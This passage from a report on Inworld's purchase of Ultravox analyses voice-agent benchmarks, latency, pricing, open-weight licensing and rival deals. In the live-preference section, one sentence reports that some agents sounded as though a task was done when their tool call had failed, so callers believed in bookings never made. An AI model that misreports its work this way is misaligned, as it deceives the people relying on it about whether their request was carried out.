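The tool use column may overstate how well all the systems call tools, because it gives credit for calling no tool when none is needed. In a sample analysis in the repository, only 3 of the 30 turns involved a tool. Ultravox's score of 293 out of 300 therefore doesn't mean 98% of its tool calls were correct.

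### How the overall score works

Each overall score in the table equals the system's lowest category score. Ultravox's lowest is 97.7% in tool use (293 of 300), and GPT Realtime's is 86.7% in instruction following (260 of 300). Under the repository's definition, however, a turn passes only if the agent succeeds on all three judged points.

The defined pass rate equals the lowest category score only when every failed turn also failed in the weakest category. This can happen, since a wrong tool call often breaks an instruction too, but it would have to happen in all four systems. Several text models in the same repository have overall scores below their lowest category score. The speech scores may therefore be the lowest category scores, which are only an upper limit on the pass rate.

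The category scores also set a lower limit. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of failures on the three points, the number of turns that pass must satisfy

300 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃) ≤ passes ≤ 300 − max(f₁, f₂, f₃)

Ultravox had 7, 6 and 2 failures, so between 285 and 293 turns passed, or 95.0% to 97.7%. GPT-Realtime-1.5, its closest rival, had 18, 20 and 0, so 87.3% to 93.3% of its turns passed. Ultravox's lowest possible score is higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5's highest, so this problem doesn't affect the ranking.

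The way scores are calculated affects comparisons with older results. In December 2025, kwindla listed GPT Realtime at 92.4%, the average of its three category scores. Daily later compared GPT Realtime's 86.7% with 94.9% for GPT-4.1, a text model, as evidence that speech models lagged behind. But the 94.9% is also an average of three category scores. Averaged the same way, GPT Realtime's later results come to 92.3%, so the gap was about 2.6 points instead of 8.2.

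Some text models did better than Ultravox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash passed all 300 turns, although the text models received the turns in writing and so couldn't mishear them. GPT-4.1, which Daily said was one of the two models most voice agents used, scored 96.3%. Ultravox thus roughly matched commonly used text models on this test, as it had claimed.

### Response latency

Response latency is the time from the end of the user's turn to the first sound of the reply. Ultravox's 0.864 seconds covers only turns without a tool call. When an agent has to look something up, as in the shop example, the average of 2.406 seconds is more relevant, and there Ultravox was slightly slower than both OpenAI models.

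The speed ranking also reversed between the December and January results. In December, Ultravox's median delay without tools was 1.684 seconds and GPT Realtime's was 1.028 seconds. In January, Ultravox's delay was about half as long as before and GPT Realtime's was about 50% longer. The repository doesn't explain the change. Daily warns that delays vary greatly between runs, and it may also have changed how it measured them. Ultravox's speed advantage is therefore less certain than its lead in accuracy.

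Daily considers 1.5 seconds the limit for natural conversation. It estimates that a well-built cascade takes about 500 milliseconds longer to respond than its language model takes to produce a first token. By that estimate, a cascade with GPT-4.1 would take about 1.04 seconds, and one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 1.35.

The same rule gives a rough estimate for Inworld, whose Realtime API used Gemini 2.5 Flash by default. That model's median time to first token was 597 milliseconds, so a well-optimized version of Inworld's cascade would take about 1.1 seconds. The estimate doesn't include any extra delay from Inworld's turn detection settings.

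### Hesitant speakers

The results were much less favorable to Ultravox in the test by Lin and colleagues, where it completed 41 of 100 requests, the fewest of six systems. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which Ultravox had beaten in Daily's test, completed the most, with 60, and even Gemini Live 2.5 completed 49. The cascade completed 45, and with only 100 requests, its lead over Ultravox could be due to chance, but GPT-Realtime-1.5's lead is probably real.

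The two tests measure different things. In Lin and colleagues' test, speakers hesitated and corrected themselves, and the hardest requests required several tool calls in a row, all of them correct. Daily scored each turn separately and counted a tool call even if it came a turn late.

Turn-taking was another weakness. Ultravox began speaking before the user had finished in 47.9% of turns, compared with 13.5% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. Lin and colleagues also found filler such as "Let me check on that" in 88% of Ultravox's responses, usually at the start.

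This habit makes Ultravox seem faster than it is. It took an average of 3.88 seconds to say its first word, less than half as long as the cascade, but it didn't call a tool until 6.01 seconds. The actual answer came after 8.40 seconds, compared with 6.89 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 4.25 for Gemini Live 3.1. Only the cascade was slower, at 10.12 seconds.

Lin and colleagues ran every system through LiveKit, a framework for building voice agents. Different turn-taking settings could change the interruption rate, but the result is consistent with UltraVAD's low default threshold, which favors quick replies over waiting. A business with hesitant callers should test Ultravox on its own recordings before relying on the 97.7% figure.

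### How rivals have improved

As of early December 2026, neither Ultravox nor Inworld appears on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, probably because it covers models that both take in and produce audio. Ultravox's model produces text, and Inworld's service is a cascade of separate models.

The leaderboard's overall index gives equal weight to scores for Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, live preference and task success. In τ-Voice, an AI model plays a customer who calls an airline, shop or phone company, and the agent passes if it leaves the company's database in the correct state. The live preference and task success scores come from calls with people.

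| System | Index | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Live preference (Elo) | Task success | Time to first audio | Cost per hour of input audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 90.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 1,051 | 93.0% | 0.80 s | $4.20 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 88.9 | 98.9% | 79.9% | 1,014 | 93.8% | 0.61 s | $4.20 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 1,062 | 94.8% | 0.81 s | $4.80 |
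| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 84.7 | 98.3% | 75.0% | 949 | 90.8% | 0.39 s | $4.15 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 83.3 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 984 | 88.3% | 1.34 s | $5.83 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 72.5 | 96.6% | 39.8% | 943 | 89.8% | 1.14 s | $4.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) | 62.8 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 1,078 | 74.1% | 0.96 s | $1.50 |

Ultravox's reasoning score of 91.8% on Big Bench Audio no longer stands out. Seventeen entries on the leaderboard exceed it, and eleven exceed 97%. The comparison is slightly unfair to both sides, because Artificial Analysis has since started counting unanswered questions as wrong and changed the model that judges the answers. Several systems now score above 99%, so the test does little to distinguish the best ones.

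Scores rose quickly with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced the model in May and reported a 15.2% improvement over GPT-Realtime-1.5 on Big Bench Audio. This means percentage points, since the leaderboard lists their scores as 96.6% and 81.4%. GPT-Realtime-2 achieved its score with reasoning set to "high". With minimal reasoning, it scored 71.8%, below its predecessor. OpenAI's default setting is "low".

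When Artificial Analysis launched its index in June, GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2%. It is now twelfth of 22, although Artificial Analysis has since changed what the index includes. Riley (2026) reported for the technology news site SiliconANGLE that Grok Voice 3.0, from the company formerly called xAI, took first place in mid-October. By early December, two versions of Phonic had overtaken Grok Voice 3.0.

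The improvement on τ-Voice matters more for businesses. GPT-Realtime-2 completed about 40% of the test's customer service calls, while Phonic 1.1 completed 83%. Customers won't know how Ultravox v0.7 compares with current rivals unless someone tests it on τ-Voice too. Pipecat's *Voice AI, measured in the open* doesn't provide that comparison either, because its newer version of the 30-turn test covers only text models.

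### What people prefer in live calls

In Artificial Analysis' live test, the Speech Agent Arena, a paid participant completes the same scenario with two hidden agents and then picks one. There are 35 scenarios, such as booking a dental appointment or asking when a pool is open, and 15 of them require the agent to use tools. The task success rate is the share of conversations in those 15 scenarios where the agent made the correct final tool call, excluding conversations where the participant strayed from the task.

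People's preferences often differ from the other measures. Phonic 1.1 ranks first on the index but fifth in live preference, and Phonic 1 ranks second and sixth. These differences are modest, since by the Elo formula people would choose the top system in live preference over Phonic 1.1 in about 54% of comparisons. But that top system, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal reasoning, ranks 20th of 22 on the index, even though preference makes up a quarter of the index.

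According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), people tended to favor agents that answered quickly and sounded natural. Some agents also sounded as though they had completed a task when the tool call had failed, so a caller could be satisfied with a booking that was never made. Speed alone isn't enough to win people over, since Gemini 4 Live is the fastest system in the table but has one of the lowest preference scores.

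In September, Artificial Analysis ranked Inworld's Realtime API 19th of 21 in this test, with an Elo score of 785 and 69.9% of tasks completed. ElevenLabs' default cascade scored 937 and completed 90.5%, so people would prefer it to Inworld's API in about 71% of comparisons. Deepgram's cascade scored 882 and completed 73.7%.

This result applies to Inworld's default setup, which used an older language model and Inworld's cheapest voice. Developers can choose better components. But the language model may not explain the gap with ElevenLabs, because Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 2.5 Flash for both services, although the arena's launch announcement lists GPT-4o Mini for ElevenLabs. The gap suggests that Inworld had more to gain from Ultravox than speech understanding, since making the right tool calls was one of v0.7's main selling points.

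Preference tests can also produce conflicting rankings. VentureBeat published a ranking by the data company Scale AI in which GPT-Realtime-1.5 came last of six, behind the older GPT Realtime. In Artificial Analysis' arena, GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 56 points higher than GPT Realtime. Scale AI's users compared pairs of spoken answers, whereas Artificial Analysis' participants chose after whole calls.

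### Prices

Ultravox still charges 5 cents a minute, including the voice. Its *Pricing Plans* lists this rate under a banner announcing the acquisition.

Ultravox charges 5 cents a minute, or $3 an hour, which it said in December 2025 was half what most providers charged. It is now cheaper than some rivals but not all. Grok Voice 3.0 costs 8 cents a minute. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $4.20 an hour for Phonic and $0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Live, but these figures are per hour of recorded questions, so the cost of a real call may differ.

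Inworld sells each part separately, and an earlier price list, Inworld's *Usage-based pricing built for scale*, charged Realtime API users only for the models they used. When Inworld cut its prices on 10 June 2026, the new rates included:

- **Speech output:** from about $10 per million characters for TTS-2 and $5 for TTS-1.5 Mini.
- **Speech recognition:** from about $0.15 an hour.
- **Dedicated processors:** from $5 an hour for each graphics processor, against about $11 from a large cloud company.

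The word "from" matters because Inworld states on its product page that the $10 rate applies "at scale", and Nevatia listed a rate of $25 on a small plan in June. The $5 rate for TTS-1.5 Mini wasn't new, as the earlier price list had offered it to small developers without a volume requirement. Inworld's announcement doesn't give the old prices, so outsiders can't check the size of the cut for each product.

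Developers can also buy Inworld's voices through other companies. LiveKit charges 1.5 cents a minute for TTS-2 and 0.9 cents for TTS-2 Flash, compared with 3 cents for Cartesia's Sonic 3.6.

### What a talkative user costs

Inworld says that consumer apps typically charge subscriptions of $5 to $10 a month. Suppose a subscriber to a language tutoring app talks with it for ten minutes a day, or 300 minutes a month. At Ultravox's rate, this costs

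300 × $0.05 = $15

The app would lose money on this user before paying for anything else. A $10 subscription covers 200 minutes a month, or less than seven minutes a day, and a $5 subscription covers half that.

Now suppose the tutor speaks for half of each conversation, which makes 150 minutes a month. Inworld equates $10 per million characters with about one cent per minute of audio, so a minute of speech is about 1,000 characters. The speech output alone then costs

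150 × 1,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1.50

At the small-plan rate of $25, it costs $3.75.

A fair comparison with Ultravox also has to include speech recognition and a language model. The estimate below assumes that recognition runs for the whole conversation and that the tutor gives 40 replies a day. It also assumes that the language model is Gemini 2.5 Flash and that it reads an average of 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation for each reply. On Inworld's earlier price list, that model cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

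| Part | Use per month | Inworld's lowest rates | Small-plan rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech output | 150,000 characters | $1.50 | $3.75 |
| Speech recognition | 5 hours | $0.75 | $1.75 |
| Language model | 3.6 million tokens in, 37,500 out | $1.17 | $1.17 |
| Total | | $3.42 | $6.67 |

A large app could therefore serve this user within a $5 subscription, while a small one would need to charge closer to $10. The language model's share of the cost is the least certain, because longer instructions or a more capable model would increase it and reusing stored input could reduce it.

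Heavy use is expensive even at the lowest rates. Inworld says that people spend more than 90 minutes a day in the social app Status. If someone talked with an AI voice for that long under the same assumptions, the speech output alone would cost $13.50 a month. Free users add to the cost, and Inworld cites an estimate that only about 3% of consumer AI users ever pay.

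## What the purchase changes for customers, open models and competitors

Before the purchase, Inworld could already sell its voices on Ultravox's platform, and anyone could download Ultravox's speech model. Buying the company gave Inworld people who had built the model, control over its future versions, and a working platform for phone agents, along with its customers. Inworld hasn't said how much it valued each of these, so any ranking is an inference.

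### What Inworld gained

Inworld probably bought Ultravox mainly for its researchers. Inworld's December timeline, in Releasebot's collection, gives the purpose of the purchase as "speech to speech". The banner now above Koch and Lower's *Thank You for an Incredible 2025* (2025) also mentions research before it mentions voice agents. Ultravox had published its training code, and training a projector takes little computing power, so Inworld could have reproduced much of the model without buying the company. The team's knowledge of which data and methods had failed is harder to copy. How much of that knowledge Inworld acquired depends on who joined, which the company hasn't disclosed.

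The model also suits Inworld Inference, a service that Inworld opened to all developers in October. The service runs a few open language models, including recent GLM and Gemma models, with software that Inworld writes for each one. Ultravox has used older GLM and Gemma models as backbones. Because training Ultravox leaves the backbone unchanged, Inworld could train a projector for a model it already runs and reuse much of that model's software. Inworld has not announced plans to do this.

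This could make calls cheaper. A voice agent sends the shop's instructions and the earlier conversation to the language model again at every turn, so most of each prompt repeats. Inworld stores the results of processing the repeated part and charges less for it. For one of its models, MiMo 2.6 Pro, a million input tokens cost $0.425 if they are new and $0.0036 if they are stored. If 90% of a prompt is stored, the average price per million tokens is

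0.1 × $0.425 + 0.9 × $0.0036 ≈ $0.046

which is 89% less. The saving applies only to input, and a phone call also needs a voice and a connection.

Ultravox's platform gave Inworld features that its own Realtime API seems to lack, such as transferring a caller to a human operator with a summary of the call. Inworld could have built these itself, but that would have taken time and required customers willing to test them on real calls.

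Ultravox's customers were probably a smaller attraction. Ultravox served businesses that answer phone calls, while Inworld describes consumer apps as its whole business. In early December, Inworld reported 75 times as many live voice conversations a day as in March. It did not say how many ran on Ultravox, so part of that growth may have come from the purchase.

### Licensing, hiring or building instead

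Licensing Ultravox's existing model would have given Inworld little, since the weights were already public. Inworld could have paid for early access to later versions, but Ultravox would have remained free to work just as closely with ElevenLabs or Cartesia. Inworld would also have depended on a startup that had raised only $17 million and that a competitor could have bought. Inworld may have acquired Ultravox partly to prevent such a purchase, though neither company has said so.

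The partnership already provided a way to learn from shared customers. Ultravox's terms for the offer required customers to complete a survey and keep their call records until April to receive credits for using Inworld's voices. The partnership didn't include a joint model. Training one would require both companies to share unreleased models and data and to agree on who owned the result.

Inworld decided to keep Ultravox's service running, which suggests that it wanted more than the staff. Hiring the researchers without buying the company would have been simpler if Inworld wanted only speech-to-speech research, but it would have left Ultravox's customers dependent on a platform without the people who maintained it.

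Inworld could realistically have built at least some of the technology itself. On 18 November, seven weeks after announcing the purchase, it released SAVA, its own model for detecting speech and the end of a speaker's turn. Inworld said SAVA already handled turn-taking in its voice products, but did not specify whether these included Ultravox's platform.

SAVA is much smaller than UltraVAD, the endpointing model that came with the purchase. It has 25.5 million parameters, about one three-hundredth as many as UltraVAD's backbone. It can run on an ordinary processor and updates its estimate every 40 milliseconds, including while the caller is still talking. Inworld tested it on 5,043 turn endings in recorded meetings:

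| Time after the turn ended | Endings SAVA had detected | Endings Smart Turn v3.2 had detected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 85.5% | 30.8% |
| 400 ms | 91.2% | 41.8% |
| 1,000 ms | 93.5% | 59.6% |

These figures don't show how often either model mistook a pause for the end of a speaker's turn. On other tests, the two scored about the same or Smart Turn did better. SAVA did worst on a set called Easy Turn, where it scored 0.51 and Smart Turn scored 0.83. Inworld suspects this is because most of that set is synthetic speech, but hasn't confirmed it.

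Inworld didn't publish a comparison of SAVA with UltraVAD. Unlike UltraVAD, SAVA processes only the caller's audio, so it can't use the agent's question to judge whether a caller who says "408" and pauses has finished. Inworld could use SAVA for most pauses and UltraVAD for the ambiguous ones. But having SAVA makes it less likely that Inworld bought Ultravox for its endpointing technology.

### What happens to the open-weight models

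Willison described the first Ultravox model as openly licensed, and Ultravox still calls its model open-weight. Users can't tell from either term what they may do with the model. In its December 2025 post about v0.7, the company says the weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but doesn't name their license. Users therefore need to read the license that comes with the version they download.

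They also need to check the license of the backbone, which comes from another company. Meta's license for Llama, for example, requires the very largest companies to get Meta's permission, even if Ultravox's own part has a permissive license.

The MIT license lets people run, change, copy and sell what it covers, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the license text. A new owner can't in practice take those rights back from people who already have a copy and follow the terms. If Inworld removed an MIT-licensed model from Hugging Face, existing users could still run it and pass it on.

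The license doesn't require anyone to fix errors, publish training data or release another version. Inworld could keep the next Ultravox model private or publish it under stricter terms. It also doesn't have to keep the current files online, so a business that relies on them should store its own copy, along with the backbone and both licenses.

Running v0.7 independently is expensive. At one byte per parameter, its GLM 4.6 backbone needs about 355 gigabytes of memory, more than four 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. A common server has eight, which would cost $40 an hour at Inworld's lowest advertised rate of $5 per processor. Ultravox's hosted service costs $3 per hour of conversation, so the server would need to handle at least 14 calls at all times to be cheaper, even before adding the cost of generating speech. Most small businesses would do better with the hosted service or an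 older Ultravox model with an 8-billion-parameter backbone, which fits on one processor.

In the acquisition announcement, Inworld promised more about speech-to-speech and improvements for Ultravox customers "in the coming weeks". Two months later, as of 2 December, its posts in Releasebot's collection had covered Inworld's own voices, hosting and audio tools, but included no new Ultravox model or weights, shutdown notice or migration guide.

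Inworld's record on openness is mixed. It published the training code for TTS-1 under the MIT license but kept the trained models private. In November, it released the weights of SAVA and of Voice Isolator, which removes background noise, under Apache 2.0, another permissive license. Inworld called Voice Isolator "our first open-source model", so it evidently didn't count the Ultravox models as its own releases.

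So far, Inworld has given away supporting tools and kept the models that produce its voices private. If that continues, a future model that both understands and produces speech would probably be closed, since it would contain Inworld's most valuable technology. A model that only understands speech and outputs text, like v0.7, would be easier to keep open. Both predictions are based on a short record.

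### What customers can expect from the platform

ElevenLabs and Cartesia now sell voices through a platform owned by a competitor. Inworld promised that nothing would change "today", but in the announcement and its later posts in Releasebot's collection, it hasn't said how long customers can keep using those voices or whether they will always cost the same as Inworld's.

Inworld has a financial reason to favor its own voices. Ultravox charges 5 cents a minute whichever voice an agent uses, and pays outside suppliers out of that when the voice is theirs. With an Inworld voice, the money stays within the company. Inworld could encourage customers to switch by charging extra for other voices or by giving its own voices new features first. It has already favored its own voices with new features to some extent, since the upgrade to TTS-2 applied only to them.

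Inworld also has good reasons to keep the rival voices. Some customers have chosen or cloned a voice that their callers know, and might leave if they lost it. When Ultravox added Inworld's voices in January 2026, it wrote that the right voice depends on the product a customer is building, which is an argument for offering voices from several suppliers.

Ultravox gave customers 17 days to switch before it withdrew the Qwen version of its model in December 2025, which offers some idea of how much warning they can expect of future changes.

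After the purchase, Inworld first moved its built-in voices to TTS-2 without a notice period, and said that pacing and intonation might differ. In late October, it began another update to TTS-2 under the same model name. A business whose agent reads out order numbers should therefore replay a few test calls regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

### How other voice AI deals compare

Other companies also brought in outside voice technology in 2026, though not always by buying a whole business. In January, Google licensed technology and hired staff from Hume AI, a startup known for models that detect and express emotion in speech, but did not take over Hume's customers.

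In June, the German translation company DeepL (2026) announced that it was adding the team and technology of Mixhalo, a San Francisco live-audio company, to speed up its work on voice AI. DeepL also described the deal as its expansion into Silicon Valley.

Deepgram's purchase of Daily in October is the closest parallel to Inworld's. Deepgram was known mainly for speech recognition and Inworld for voices, and each bought a company that helps developers build complete agents. Both buyers had already worked with the companies they bought. Deepgram had supplied transcription for Daily's products since 2019, Dina reported, while Inworld had publicly supplied voices to Ultravox for eight months.

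| Deal | What the buyer took on | What happened to the existing product |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Hume AI, January | A technology license and staff | Google did not take over the company |
| DeepL and Mixhalo, June | Team and technology | DeepL's stated aim was to improve its own voice AI |
| Inworld and Ultravox, September | Team members, models, platform and customers | Platform continues, with no stated end date |
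| Deepgram and Daily, October | Team, network, products and Pipecat | Products continue, and Pipecat gets a foundation |

In *Why Deepgram's acquisition of Pipecat maker is a big deal*, Mehta (2026) quoted Hermes Frangoudis, who works with developers at the infrastructure company Agora, predicting such mergers. Frangoudis argued that selling only speech recognition wasn't viable in the long term because competitors were adding the other parts of a voice agent. Mehta partly disagreed about Deepgram, which had already released a text-to-speech model, but agreed that making models might not be enough.

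Inworld also faces more text-to-speech competitors than it did a year ago, and developers can switch suppliers fairly easily. A customer that uses Inworld for speech understanding, phone calls and hosting as well has more to rebuild if it leaves.

### The Pipecat foundation

Pipecat connects speech recognition, a language model and text-to-speech from whichever suppliers a developer chooses. Daily co-founder Kwindla Hultman Kramer, who is now Deepgram's head of open source, says Pipecat has more than 200 integrations with other products and almost 400 contributors. Its value depends on continued support from Deepgram's competitors.

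To reassure them, Deepgram (2026) promised to keep Pipecat free under its existing BSD license, which is similar to the MIT license, and to help set up an independent Pipecat Foundation. A steering committee that includes some of Deepgram's competitors will manage the foundation. This arrangement addresses who decides how the software develops, which a license can't do. If Deepgram wanted Pipecat to work best with its own speech recognition, other companies would have a formal way to object.

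Deepgram may still have more influence than the others. Dina reported that 18 engineers built Pipecat, and the Daily team is joining Deepgram. A company that employs most of the people who write the code can shape the software through what they work on, even without a majority on the committee. The foundation is too new to have a record, and its independence will depend partly on whether other members pay engineers to contribute.

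Inworld has announced nothing similar for Ultravox. A foundation would suit Ultravox less well because a speech model, unlike Pipecat, doesn't need its competitors' cooperation to be useful. Inworld could still reassure users by committing to release future weights or guaranteeing a notice period before it removes outside voices.

### Does one owner mean lower costs and shorter delays?

Ultravox has long argued that using fewer separate components reduces delay and cost. It bought its voices from other companies, so its website's claim that it can guarantee reliability "since we control our whole stack" was never entirely true. The acquisition puts the speech model and Inworld's voices under one company's control.

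There is good evidence that owning the software that runs the models reduces costs. Inworld attributed its June price cuts to that software, and in October it reported that the same hardware could handle 1.8 times as many requests to one Gemma model as in September. But the price cuts came before the purchase, and Google trained the Gemma model, so Inworld can reduce the cost of running a model it doesn't own. Ultravox's price has stayed at 5 cents a minute, so its customers haven't saved money.

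The evidence on delay is weaker. Inworld says TTS-2 Flash can begin speaking in 20 milliseconds on its servers, compared with 100 for TTS-2. Saving 80 milliseconds would shorten Ultravox's median delay of 864 milliseconds by about 9%. But that gain comes from a faster model, which developers can also buy through LiveKit. Common ownership could save more time by putting the speech model and the voice in the same data center, so that text doesn't have to travel between companies. Inworld hasn't published a measurement of that saving for Ultravox agents.

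Deepgram and the Pipecat team are trying to get one of the benefits of integration without common ownership. On the day of the acquisition announcement, Deepgram introduced the Real-Time Context Standard, an open protocol for passing information about a conversation between different suppliers' models. It covers three things:

1. What the audio contains besides clear words, such as a whisper or a word that the software couldn't make out.
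2. How the language model should use that information.
3. How the reply should sound.

In the shop example, speech recognition could pass on that the caller sounds irritated, along with an instruction to apologize before giving the order's status. The text-to-speech model could then receive a request for a calm voice. The instruction to apologize addresses Mangla's finding that leading models made better use of a caller's emotion only when they were told what to do about it.

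Scott Stephenson, Deepgram's chief executive, told Mehta in an interview that developers felt they had to choose between cascades, which lose context, and speech-to-speech models, which are expressive but harder to control. He said the standard would give them the benefits of both. This is unproven, since the announcement reports no test results and an incorrect label could make an agent's reply worse. If the standard does work, Inworld will have a weaker case for owning every part.

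### How much choice developers keep

Inworld and Ultravox each restrict choice in the part they are known for:

| Product | Choice of language model | Choice of voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ultravox Realtime | Ultravox's own models | Inworld, ElevenLabs and Cartesia |
| Inworld's Realtime API | More than 200 models from many companies | Inworld |
| Pipecat | Many suppliers | Many suppliers |

A combined product could offer the wider selection of both language models and voices, or the narrower selection of each. If Inworld moved Ultravox customers to the Realtime API as it works today, they would gain language models but lose the ElevenLabs and Cartesia voices. This is the most concrete way the purchase could reduce choice, though Inworld hasn't announced such a move.

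The purchase hasn't removed any options so far, and some customers may not want more. A small shop may prefer one bill and one company to call when something breaks, while a large call center is more likely to want the option to replace a voice or model that performs badly with its callers.

Developers can limit their dependence on Inworld by using Ultravox inside Pipecat, which has been possible since January 2026. Ultravox then handles the whole spoken exchange as one service, and developers can later replace it with another speech-to-speech service or a cascade without rebuilding the rest of the application, though they would still have to adjust prompts and repeat their tests. Pipecat's main engineers now work for Deepgram, which competes with Inworld, so this route relies on the foundation to keep support for Ultravox as good as support for Deepgram's own products.
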